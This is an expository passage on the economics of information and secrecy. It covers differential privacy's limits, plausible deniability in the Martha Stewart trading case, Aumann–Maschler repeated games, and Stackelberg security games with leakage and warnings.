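When the employer also knows who is qualified, the rank hides the group of people at the top and bottom of the scale, which qualification alone would partly reveal, but exposes the group of everyone in the middle. On average, qualification alone reveals 0.12 bits about the group, while qualification and rank together reveal 0.40. So if the employer will learn who is qualified anyway, an honest report of qualification reveals less about the group than the perfectly private rank does.

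The ranking assumes that the employer will never learn whether the applicant is qualified, which is what the signal was meant to help it predict. Without that assumption, the recommender would need a signal that also meets the separation criterion, meaning that it gives no further information about the applicant's group once the employer knows whether the applicant is qualified. In this example, no useful signal meets both requirements.

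### No useful release is safe from everything

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that no useful database can meet this standard against every kind of side information. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of different nationalities, and someone has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone reveals little about her height, but combined with the database it reveals her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

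The general proof uses the useful information as a one-time pad. Suppose a hospital is about to publish whether most of its patients smoke, and outsiders consider both answers equally likely. Someone who has seen the records remarks that either most patients smoke and a certain patient has diabetes, or neither is true. If the two facts are unrelated, the remark alone reveals nothing about the patient. Once the hospital publishes its statistic, anyone who heard the remark can work out whether the patient has diabetes.

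For a longer secret, the proof uses a longer key extracted from many published answers. It requires that the answers be hard enough to predict and that the data contain a secret the release does not already disclose. Making the answers less exact does not protect the secret as long as they stay close to the true ones, because the attacker can correct the errors.

Encryption avoids this difficulty because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but the legitimate user of a public database may also be the attacker. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) concludes that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". A release is useful because people could not predict it, and this unpredictability also lets it serve as a key.

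Dwork and Naor concede that the attacker in their proof is arguably contrived. Someone who had seen the hospital's records and wanted to expose the patient could just state the diagnosis. But side information can also arise without anyone planning to expose a secret. People can repeat a remark about someone's height, and the employer in the hiring example gets its side information just by employing people.

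Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of each output. Any outcome is therefore almost equally likely whether or not Terry Gross contributes her data, though someone may still learn her height. For example, suppose an insurer that consults the database would refuse her with probability 10 percent if her record were missing. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1, including her record can raise that probability to at most about 11 percent. This limit holds whatever the insurer already knows. Even for someone who knew every other record, the output could change the odds that hers was included by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 1.1.

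Differential privacy gives an individual a good reason to take part in a survey, since staying out would hardly have protected her. It offers less to an operator who wants to hide how many of its machines are decoys, because that number is a fact about the whole network, and differential privacy is designed to let people publish such facts.

### An action that needs an explanation

An observer who cannot decode a message may still notice that the receiver has acted on some information. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2003), Martha Stewart's broker had an assistant tell her on December 27, 2001, that ImClone's chief executive and his daughter were selling all the ImClone stock in their accounts at the broker's firm. She promptly sold her 3,928 shares. The next day, ImClone announced that regulators had refused to accept its application for a cancer drug, and by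 the end of the following trading day the stock had dropped 16 percent.

Stewart and the broker said they had decided earlier that she would sell if the price fell below $60. The SEC alleged that they had made this up. Cheng and colleagues use the case to introduce *plausible deniability*, because the explanation justifies the sale by the share price, which everyone could see, without mentioning a tip.

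In one model, the receiver might be an investor who can sell, hold or buy, and who would hold if there were no news. Everyone sees a piece of public news and the sender's message, which is secret in Shannon's sense, but only the sender and the investor know how the message relates to the news. Outsiders know that better prospects make her more inclined to buy, but not how cautious she is. Deniability requires that, whatever the investor's preferences, some investor of the same general kind could have chosen each of her actions after seeing only the public news.

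What the news can explain depends on whether it is *directional*, meaning that its probability only rises or only falls as the state gets better. Suppose a company's prospects are bad, middling or good, and the news has these probabilities:

| Prospects | Gloomy news | Mixed news | Upbeat news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

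Gloomy news can explain selling or holding but not buying, because it makes worse states more likely and so gives an investor who would otherwise have held even less reason to buy. Similarly, upbeat news can explain buying or holding but not selling. Mixed news can explain all three. It makes middling prospects more likely relative to both extremes, so one investor might buy because disaster looks less likely, while another might sell because a boom looks less likely.

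So after gloomy news, the sender may only tell the investor things that would never make her buy. Cheng and colleagues prove that no combination of gloomy news and a message can become more likely as prospects improve. Any such pattern is a mixture of steps, in which the combination is equally likely in every state up to some cutoff and impossible above it. Separating the steps tells the investor more than mixing them, so the best code uses only steps. This is why, after directional news, she learns at most that the state lies on one side of a cutoff.

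For these probabilities, the best code has five messages:

| Message | Probability in every state | After gloomy news | After mixed news | After upbeat news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Any state | Does not occur | Does not occur |
| 2 | 0.2 | Bad or middling | Good | Does not occur |
| 3 | 0.3 | Bad | Middling | Good |
| 4 | 0.2 | Does not occur | Bad | Middling or good |
| 5 | 0.2 | Does not occur | Does not occur | Any state |

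After mixed news, the message always reveals the state. After gloomy news, message 3 strengthens the case for selling, while message 1 returns the investor to her prior, so she holds. If secrecy were the only requirement, the sender could design the code so that gloomy news and the message together always revealed the state, because the probabilities of gloomy news add up to exactly 1. But an investor who learned this way that prospects were good might buy after gloomy news, and she would have no innocent explanation for the purchase.

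The same design could protect a whistleblower. A compliance officer could act on a routine report that reveals nothing by itself, as long as the officer already knew enough to justify intervening.

Deniability in this sense requires only that some investor could have acted this way, however few would. If one investor in a hundred would sell everything after a modest fall in price, an observer who knows that figure would still consider a tip more likely after seeing a complete sale. The model also assumes that outsiders cannot check the receiver's reasons. A falling share price can explain a sale, but investigators questioned Stewart about the supposed agreement and did not believe her. The SEC (2006) later announced that she would pay about $195,000 to settle its charges.

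An outsider could not work out the code in the table from a single case, but anyone who watched for long enough would notice that message 4 never follows gloomy news. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly should keep changing the code on a schedule agreed in advance.

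## How much private knowledge can a player use in a repeated conflict without revealing it?

In a long conflict, an informed party has to act repeatedly, and an opponent who watches its moves can gradually work out what it knows. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analyzed this problem between 1966 and 1968, partly with Richard Stearns, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Forges, a main theme of the reports was that American forces would reveal their information by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run.

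In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game. A state, drawn at random before the first round, determines the payoffs in every round. Only one player learns the state. The other knows the prior probabilities and sees every move, but not the payoffs. Both care about their average payoff over a very large number of rounds, so no single round matters much. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* uses three small games to show how much the informed player's best strategy depends on the payoffs.

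### When to use knowledge and when to ignore it

Suppose a poacher knows which of two woods the deer live in. Each night he visits one wood and a ranger watches one. He catches a deer, worth 1 to him, if he goes to the deer's wood while the ranger watches the other. In the morning, she can tell from his footprints where he went, but not whether he caught anything.

| Poacher visits | Deer east, ranger west | Deer east, ranger east | Deer west, ranger west | Deer west, ranger east |
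|---|---|---|---|---|
| East wood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West wood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the ranger considers both woods equally likely to hold the deer. If there were only one night, the poacher would go to the wood with the deer and succeed half the time. But if he did this every night, she would learn from his first footprints where the deer were. She would watch that wood from then on, and he would catch no more deer.

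He does better to ignore what he knows and toss a coin each night to choose a wood. He then picks the right wood half the time, and on half of those nights the ranger is in the other wood, so he catches a deer on a quarter of all nights. The ranger learns nothing about the deer from his footprints.

More generally, let p be the probability the ranger assigns to the deer being in the east wood. A poacher who ignores what he knows is in effect playing a game whose payoffs are averages of those in the two states, weighted by p and 1 − p. The *value* of this game, u(p), is the highest expected payoff he can guarantee himself and the lowest she can hold him to. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), which he guarantees by visiting the east wood with probability 1 − p. When p is 0.8, for example, he goes there on only a fifth of nights, because the ranger mostly watches the likelier wood, and he catches a deer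 16 percent of the time.

In the second game, the informed player should do the opposite. Each day, a convoy takes one of two roads and the enemy shells one. Only one road is within range of the enemy's guns, and only the convoy knows which. The convoy loses 1 if it takes the exposed road while the enemy is shelling it.

| Convoy takes | South exposed, enemy shells north | South exposed, enemy shells south | North exposed, enemy shells north | North exposed, enemy shells south |
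|---|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| South road | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the south road is exposed, a convoy that ignores its knowledge can guarantee only u(p) = −p(1 − p), a loss of 1/4 per day at equal odds. A convoy that always takes the safe road reveals the secret on the first day but never loses anything, because the enemy cannot use the information.

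Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is Cav u(p). Cav u, the *concavification* of u, is the lowest concave curve on or above the graph of u, the same construction that gave the prosecutor's best result. For the poacher, u is already concave, so he gains nothing by using his knowledge. For the convoy, u is 0 at both endpoints and negative between them, so its concavification is 0 everywhere. The convoy gets this value by revealing the state.

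### Revealing part of a secret

In the third game, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left, Middle or Right. The entries are the informed player's payoffs in the two states, a and b:

| | a, Left | a, Middle | a, Right | b, Left | b, Middle | b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the state can hold the informed player to 0 by choosing Middle in state a and Left in state b, so full revelation yields 0 in the long run. Ignoring the state does no better when the states are equally likely, because the opponent can choose Right, against which either row yields 2 in one state and −2 in the other.

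If p is the probability of state a, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. Its graph has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and falls to 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. The concavification is 1 between the peaks, so the long-run value at p = 1/2 is 1.

To reach it, the informed player must move the opponent's belief from 1/2 to one of the two peaks, with equal probability. It can do this through its choice of row, using Aumann and Maschler's *splitting lemma*, the recipe that gave the prosecutor's 3/7. The probability of Top must be 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4 in state a and 1/2 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4 in state b. The informed player draws a row once with these probabilities, then plays it forever.

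An opponent who sees Top raises the probability of state a to 3/4. It then expects to lose 3 if it chooses Left and 1 if it chooses Middle or Right, so it cannot reduce its expected loss below 1. If it sees Bottom, it lowers the probability to 1/4, and the expected losses from Left and Middle are swapped. The opponent knows too little about the state to choose confidently between Left and Middle, and the informed player's row is correlated with the state strongly enough that Right also loses 1 on average.

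The lottery depends on the prior probability p of state a. At p = 0.4, the informed player should choose Top with probability 9/16 in state a and 1/8 in state b, which leads to the same two posteriors, 1/4 and 3/4. If p is below 1/4 or above 3/4, the player should reveal nothing.

### How the opponent enforces the limit

The informed player cannot do better than Cav u(p) in the long run, because it can shift the opponent's belief substantially in only a limited number of rounds. The belief shifts whenever the player's moves depend on the state. Its expected change in each round is zero, so the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at equal odds. At those odds, the belief shifts by 0.1 or more in at most 25 rounds on average, even if the conflict lasts a million rounds.

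In the remaining rounds, the informed player's moves barely depend on the state. If the opponent plays its best strategy for its current belief, the informed player gets little more than the value of u at that belief. The opponent's possible beliefs average to p, so the informed player's average payoff cannot stay above Cav u(p).

The opponent has to know the informed player's strategy to calculate its belief in this way. A theorem David Blackwell published in 1956 provides a method that works without that knowledge. The ranger could track the share of nights on which the poacher visited the east wood while she watched the west, which is his success rate if the deer are in the east. She could also track the share on which he visited the west wood while she watched the east.

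She aims to keep both tallies at or below 1/4. If only the first is above 1/4, she watches the east wood, and if only the second is, she watches the west. If both are above 1/4, she chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the two excesses. Any excess shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the poacher does, so his long-run success rate is at most 1/4 wherever the deer are.

With other priors, the opponent finds its targets by drawing the tangent to Cav u at p and reading its height at each end. If the ranger thinks the deer are in the east wood with probability 0.8, her targets are 0.04 for the east and 0.64 for the west. She accepts frequent losses in the unlikely case, and the weighted average of the two targets is again 0.16.

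Renault reports that the theorem also holds when the opponent sees only an imperfect signal of each move. The informed player can then use its knowledge without revealing it, provided that each signal has the same probability in every state. In this case, u(p) becomes the most the player can guarantee while meeting that condition. For instance, if rain washed away the footprints every night, the poacher could always go straight to the deer and would succeed half the time.

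Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of the theorem to goals other than a high average. An investor may care about how much profits fluctuate, for example, and a research program may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. Their result covers any payoff that stays the same when the players change their moves in finitely many rounds. The informed player can still guarantee exactly Cav u(p), where u is now the value of the whole game when that player ignores its knowledge. The player needs to reveal information only once, at the start.

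However, the opponent can no longer keep tallies, because there are no payoffs per round. If it knows the informed player's strategy, it can hold that player to roughly Cav u(p) by playing well for its current belief and changing its play whenever the belief has moved far enough. Without that knowledge, it may fail. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which, for every strategy the opponent fixes in advance, the informed player has one that gets more than Cav u(p). With average payoffs, by contrast, the informed player loses nothing in the long run if the opponent knows its strategy.

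### The same split, with and without commitment

Forges shows how closely this theory matches Bayesian persuasion. In one of her examples, the sender's payoff, graphed against the receiver's belief, has the same two peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. From a prior of 1/2, the sender's best experiment has two possible results, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 in one state and 3/4 and 1/4 in the other. This is the same lottery as in the three-column game, and the sender's best payoff is again the height of the concavification.

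The graph in persuasion shows the sender's payoff when the receiver pursues its own interests, while the graph in the repeated game shows the informed player's payoff when the opponent is trying to minimize that payoff.

The informed player also cannot commit as the persuader can, so it will follow the lottery only if neither row gives it a higher payoff. The three-column game meets this condition. If the opponent alternates between Middle and Right after Top, the informed player's payoff alternates between 0 and 2 in state a and between 4 and −2 in state b, averaging 1 in both. If the opponent alternates between Left and Right after Bottom, the average is also 1 in both states.

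If the opponent alternated regardless of what happened next, the informed player could easily exploit this in state b by opening with Top and then switching to Bottom, for an average of 3. Blackwell's method prevents this by holding the average to 1 in each state, whatever the informed player does. Forges therefore questions Kamenica and Gentzkow's remark that Nash equilibrium implicitly allows for commitment. In her view, their problem corresponds only to the first part of Aumann and Maschler's, and the harder part was to show that the informed player cannot guarantee more.

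### Short conflicts

Knowledge is worth more per round in a short conflict, because the opponent has less time to exploit what it learns. In a single round of the three-column game at equal odds, the informed player can use its knowledge fully and expect a payoff of 2, twice the long-run value.

Over two nights, the poacher should ignore his knowledge on the first night and use it on the second. He then expects 1/4 on the first night and 1/2 on the second, an average of 3/8. If he went straight to the deer on the first night, he would expect 1/2 that night and nothing on the next.

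Renault shows that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer, and that its excess over Cav u(p) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For the poacher at equal odds, the excess is at most 1/√T, so he cannot expect to average more than 0.35 over 100 nights.

The total gain from private knowledge can keep growing even when its average value per round falls to zero. In a game that Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir analyzed, Cav u is zero everywhere, but when both states are equally likely, the informed player can expect to gain roughly 0.4√T in total over T rounds. That is about 4 over 100 rounds and 40 over 10,000.

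### A secret that changes

If the deer sometimes move, old footprints become less useful to the ranger. Suppose that each day the deer stay in the same wood with probability α and otherwise switch. At α = 1/2, yesterday's footprints are useless, so the poacher can go straight to the deer every night and succeed half the time. For α between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is α/(4α − 1), which falls to 0.4 at α = 2/3.

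At that point, the poacher does best by using his knowledge only part of the time. If he always went to the deer, the ranger would watch the wood he had last visited. The deer stay there two times in three, so the poacher would succeed only a third of the time. If he ignored his knowledge, he would succeed a quarter of the time. The solution becomes much more complicated as the deer move less often, and Renault poses the value at α = 0.9 as an open question.

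*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which the state can change at any moment and players give less weight to later payoffs. When the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent's belief moves toward the long-run frequencies of the two states. The informed player's best strategy may alternate between revealing nothing and revealing information.

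In Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' version of the poacher's game, the deer can leave the east wood but never come back. The poacher should still reveal nothing. If the ranger starts out certain that the deer are in the east, the poacher would get nothing if they stayed there. With the rates used in this version, he gets 1/6, because the possibility of a move gives him a new secret. In the convoy's game, the informed player should keep revealing the state, and again loses nothing by doing so.

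A third example calls for a mixture of the two. Both players choose between two options, and the payoff is 0 unless their choices match. Matching on the first option gives the informed player 1 in the first state and −2 in the second, while matching on the second option gives 2 and −1, respectively. The state can change from the first to the second but not back. If both sides know that the game starts in the first state, the informed player should signal a change as soon as it happens, but also give false alarms, so that the first alarm is false with probability 0.43. It then reveals nothing while the opponent's probability for the first state falls from 0.43 to 1/3. After that, it keeps this probability at 1/3 until it reveals, at a random time, that the second state has arrived.

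In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, Shaiderman (2025) studies a sender who commits to a rule for signaling a changing state. He shows that a more patient sender never gets a higher average payoff if the receiver's initial belief matches the long-run frequencies of the states. The proof uses a receiver who sometimes forgets all past signals. Each time this happens, the receiver's belief returns to the long-run frequencies and the sender can start afresh. A less patient sender is in a similar position to one whose receiver forgets more often.

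Shaiderman proves the same result for repeated games such as the poacher's. When the deer stay put two days in three and the ranger starts with equal odds on where they are, a poacher who cares only about tonight can expect a payoff of 1/2, while a very patient one averages close to 0.4. But patience helps if the ranger starts out knowing where the deer are, because the poacher can then expect nothing tonight but his long-run average is still 0.4.

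A changing state can also make the starting point matter less. When the state is fixed, the best known general bound on the gap between the value and its long-run limit shrinks like √(1 − δ) as δ, the weight of each round relative to the one before, approaches 1. When the state mixes, so that its starting point eventually becomes irrelevant, Shaiderman's bound on the gap shrinks faster, almost in proportion to 1 − δ.

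### One secret in two conflicts

A secret is harder to use when it matters in more than one conflict. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) models an informed player who faces two opponents at once, each of whom sees the moves in both games. The United States, for example, might want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position.

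Suppose the same state determines the payoffs in the poacher's game and the three-column game, and both opponents start at equal odds. If neither opponent could see the other game, the informed player could get 1/4 from the first and 1 from the second. But if the ranger can see the three-column game, the split that earns 1 there also moves her belief to 1/4 or 3/4. The informed player then gets only 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 from the poacher's game, so he can guarantee at most 1.1875 in total instead of 1.25.

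Pahl shows that an equilibrium can still give the informed player the full 1.25. In the three-column game, he plays Top in every round, so his moves reveal nothing, while his opponent alternates between Middle and Right. He averages 1 in either state. The opponent would lose less for a while by always choosing Right, but he would respond by splitting its belief, which would bring the average back to 1. Other equilibria give him any total between 1.1875 and 1.25. He can guarantee only 1.1875, because higher totals depend on his opponents following the expected pattern.

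Sometimes no equilibrium avoids the loss. This happens when the three-column game is replaced with one in which the informed player gets 1 if his move matches the state and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the opponent does. On its own, this game would bring him 1 per round. But to earn that, he has to match the state every round, and the ranger learns from his moves where the deer are. Pahl proves that every equilibrium gives him a total of exactly 1, so he loses the entire 1/4 from the poacher's game.

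When a sender uses public signals to persuade two receivers, informing one may spoil its plans for the other. The sender can avoid this problem by sending each receiver a private signal. But if its interests are exactly opposed to those of both receivers, it does no worse with public signals, because its best policy is to tell neither receiver anything. In the matching game, the informed player earns nothing from his secret unless he acts on it, so he cannot protect it by staying silent.

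## Why would a defender publish its rule instead of keeping it secret?

A poacher who tosses a coin to choose which wood to poach in loses nothing if the ranger finds out about the coin, unless she also finds out how it landed. Defenders often want this kind of protection, because an attacker who watches for long enough, or has an accomplice inside, may learn how the defense works.

Cryptographers have long designed ciphers this way. Wikipedia's *Security through obscurity* summarizes Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, as the rule that a system's security should depend on its key and not on an obscure design. An obscure design protects a system only while the adversary does not know how it works. A key is a better secret because its owner can quickly replace it after a leak. An owner who draws the key at random can also calculate how likely an attacker is to guess it.

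In a game, the defender's rule corresponds to the design, and the particular draw, such as tonight's guard position, corresponds to the key. The attacker can know the rule as long as the draw stays secret.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 1 and 2, and an attacker attacks one of them. If that target is unguarded, the defender loses its value and the attacker gains the same amount. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything.

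If the guard protects the smaller target with probability 1/3 and the larger with probability 2/3, an attack on the smaller costs 2/3 × 1 on average and an attack on the larger costs 1/3 × 2. Both come to 2/3, so the attacker gains nothing by studying the rule. Other rules do worse against an attacker who knows them:

| Rule | Loss if the attacker knows the rule | Loss if he also knows today's post |
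|---|---|---|
| Always at the larger target | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the smaller target | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time at each | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 at the smaller, 2/3 at the larger | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The last column shows why the draw has to stay secret. If the attacker can see where the guard is, the best random rule does worse than always guarding the larger target.

Keeping the rule secret as well would not help against a capable attacker. He can strike the smaller target two thirds of the time and the larger one third, which gives him an expected payoff of 2/3 wherever the guard stands, even if he doesn't know the rule. Secrecy helps only against an attacker who chooses badly. For instance, a guard who always stayed at the larger target would stop an attacker who always struck it, until the attacker noticed.

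### Letting the attacker watch first

In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a random assignment of its guards, and the attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. For each target, each side has one payoff if an attack meets a guard and another if it doesn't. A guard always makes an attack better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems based on such games. ARMOR scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigned armed marshals to American flights.

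When interests are not exactly opposed, a player can gain by announcing its rule. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a game outside security, in which the leader picks a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which pays it 1 more than Bottom in either column. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 1. But suppose the leader commits to tossing a coin between the rows. The follower now expects 0.5 from either column. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favor, it plays Right, and the leader averages 2.5. (The leader could make the follower strictly prefer Right by playing Bottom slightly more than half the time, so little depends on the tie.)

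A defender can steer an attacker in the same way. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a defender who does not know which targets an attacker values most. The defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended, or by leaving it more vulnerable than necessary even when reducing the risk there would cost nothing, because making one place safer can send the attacker to a place the defender cares about more. In their model, the defender prefers its allocation to be public.

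### What if nobody is watching?

A defender often cannot tell whether an attacker has studied its rule. If he has, the Stackelberg strategy is best, but if he has not, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the defender would want a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Under those conditions, the defender can play a Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker has studied its rule.

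The proof has two steps. The first is to show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. This is a standard fact about zero-sum games, and it carries over to this game because one can replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's and adjust how often the attacker strikes each target so that the defender's incentives stay the same.

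Second, the best strategy to announce leaves the attacker no more than this minimum. If a strategy left him more, the defender could guard all his favorite targets more heavily without making him prefer others. Flexible schedules make this possible because the defender can remove a guard from one target without changing how the others are guarded. The attacker would still strike one of the same targets but would meet a guard more often, so the defender would do better.

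The first step also means the defender cannot choose the "wrong" Nash strategy, because each of its Nash strategies forms an equilibrium with every one of the attacker's. At the Los Angeles airport, where each guard could cover any single target, the defender's best strategy is usually also unique.

A defender may get a higher payoff by announcing a strategy than by keeping the same strategy secret. An attacker who has only guessed the rule may strike either of two targets if he is indifferent between them. A defender who announces the rule can shift its probabilities slightly so that the attacker prefers the target where the defender would rather be attacked.

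The result can fail when schedules are rigid. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker is interested only in the first two:

| | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Target 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1, which could be a decoy. If the defender commits to guarding targets 1 and 2 half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from either one. If he breaks the tie in the defender's favor, he chooses target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. Without commitment, the defender always guards targets 1 and 2, because nobody attacks targets 3 and 4. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could protect target 2 alone, this conflict would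 disappear. The defender would always guard target 2 and guard target 1 two thirds of the time, which is a Nash strategy and gives the defender about 9.67.

The result can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. In another example, a defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker strikes two. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender loses 11, or 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other targets, the defender loses 3, or nothing if it is guarded. If the defender announces that it will guard the first target two thirds of the time, the attacker strikes the other two, and the defender expects to lose 5. If the attacker cannot see the rule, guarding the first target does not deter him, and he attacks it anyway. A guard there would reduce the loss by only 1, so the defender uses its guard elsewhere and expects to lose 12.5.

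Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings to see how common such cases are. With a single attack and rigid schedules, the Stackelberg strategy they computed failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the share fell to zero as they added more possible schedules. With two or three attacks, it failed much more often.

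They also propose a model in which the attacker sees the announced rule with some probability. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice for the defender at any probability. Otherwise, the best strategy may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy.

### When part of the draw leaks

In practice, an attacker may learn something about the draw too. He might see on his way in whether one entrance has a guard, and if the defender's assignments follow a pattern, he can infer something about the other entrances. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) study a zero-sum game in which a defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 if the target is guarded and −1 if it isn't.

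Without a leak, the defender should guard each of the first two targets two thirds of the time and each of the others one third of the time. Its expected payoff is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes. It can reach these frequencies with many different combinations of guard positions, which matter only if something leaks. The table compares three rules when the attacker may see whether target 1 has a guard:

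| Which targets have guards | Payoff with no leak | Payoff if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (probability 2/3), or 3 and 4 (1/3) | 0 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs, in suitable proportions | 0 | −0.89 |
| 1 and 2 (5/9), 1 and 3 (2/9), or 1 and 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the first rule, one look at target 1 reveals both positions. The second rule guards each target just as often but makes the positions less closely related, so the attacker learns less about the other three targets. The third rule is the best when the leak is certain. It uses pooling: it always puts a guard at target 1, so the attacker sees the same thing every day and learns nothing. This leaves the defender 0.33 worse off than the best it could do without a leak.

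Leaks also make the defender's calculation harder, because the defender has to consider how often both targets in each pair have guards at the same time. Without leaks, it only has to find how often to guard each target, which is easy even with many targets. Xu and colleagues show that leaks make a central step in the usual solution method NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve it quickly in every large case. The step stays manageable if only a few targets can leak.

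The traditional method for scheduling security in this kind of game mixes at most one more combination of guarded targets than there are targets, so a single observation can rule out most of the combinations. As a shortcut to a better rule, Xu and colleagues keep how often each target is guarded but make the combinations as random as possible. They tested this on data from the Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. When any target could leak, the more random schedules did almost as well as the best possible rule. In the simulations, the loss from leaks under the best rule was about half the loss under the traditional method.

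An attacker can also cause a leak on purpose. In *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games*, Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak model an attacker who makes a preliminary move to learn about the current draw before the main attack.

### Warning an attacker off

The defender can sometimes do better by deliberately revealing part of the draw than by revealing nothing. Suppose a guard protects a target half the time, and an attacker who has reached the target cannot see whether the guard is there. If he attacks, he gains 2 when there is no guard and loses 1 when there is one. If he leaves, he gets 0. He expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from attacking, so he always attacks.

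Now let the defender commit to a warning that a guard is present. It always gives the warning when this is true, and half the time when it is false. Over 100 days:

| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 25 |
| No warning | 0 | 25 |

The attacker knows that a third of the warnings are false. After a warning, he still thinks there is a 2/3 chance of a guard, so his expected payoff from attacking is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. If he stays away when indifferent, the warnings deter him on 75 percent of days. On the other 25 percent, he gets no warning, so he knows that there is no guard and attacks.

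Like the prosecutor, the defender mixes in as many false warnings as it can without making its warnings useless. If it warned every day, the attacker would return to his prior of one half and attack. The defender is tempted to give more warnings than it announced, and the scheme works only if it resists.

Whether the defender gains from the warnings depends on its loss L from an attack on the unguarded target and its gain G from catching an attacker. On 25 of the 75 days with warnings there is no guard, so the defender avoids losing 25L in total. On the other 50 it would have caught the attacker, so it gives up 50G. The warnings therefore benefit it only if L is more than twice G. For instance, if L is 2 and G is 0, the warnings cut its average loss from 1 to 0.5.

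In a zero-sum game, L is 2 and G is 1, so the two sides of this calculation are equal and the defender loses 0.5 per day with or without the warnings. No other message would help, because the attacker can always ignore what the defender tells him. Information therefore cannot lower his expected payoff, and in a zero-sum game the defender gains only when that payoff falls.

Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues prove the general condition in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015). If the attacker would otherwise strike, the defender can gain from warnings exactly when the ratio of L to G exceeds the ratio of the attacker's gain to his penalty. Warnings never leave the attacker worse off, and under the defender's best warning rule, the attacker does exactly as well as he would without them. In the example, he attacks on only 25 days but gains 2 each time, so he still averages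 0.5.

When the defender's ratio is lower than the attacker's and the attacker would otherwise stay away, the defender can gain by inviting an attack. Suppose L and G are both 1 for the defender, and a guard is present 80 percent of the time, so the attacker expects −0.4 from attacking and stays away. The defender commits to sending a signal every time there is no guard and half the time there is one. After the signal, the probability of a guard is 2/3, and an attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favor attacks. Over 100 days, the defender catches him 40 times and suffers 20 successful attacks, for an average gain of 0.2 per day. Xu and colleagues mention honeypots as targets where this makes sense.

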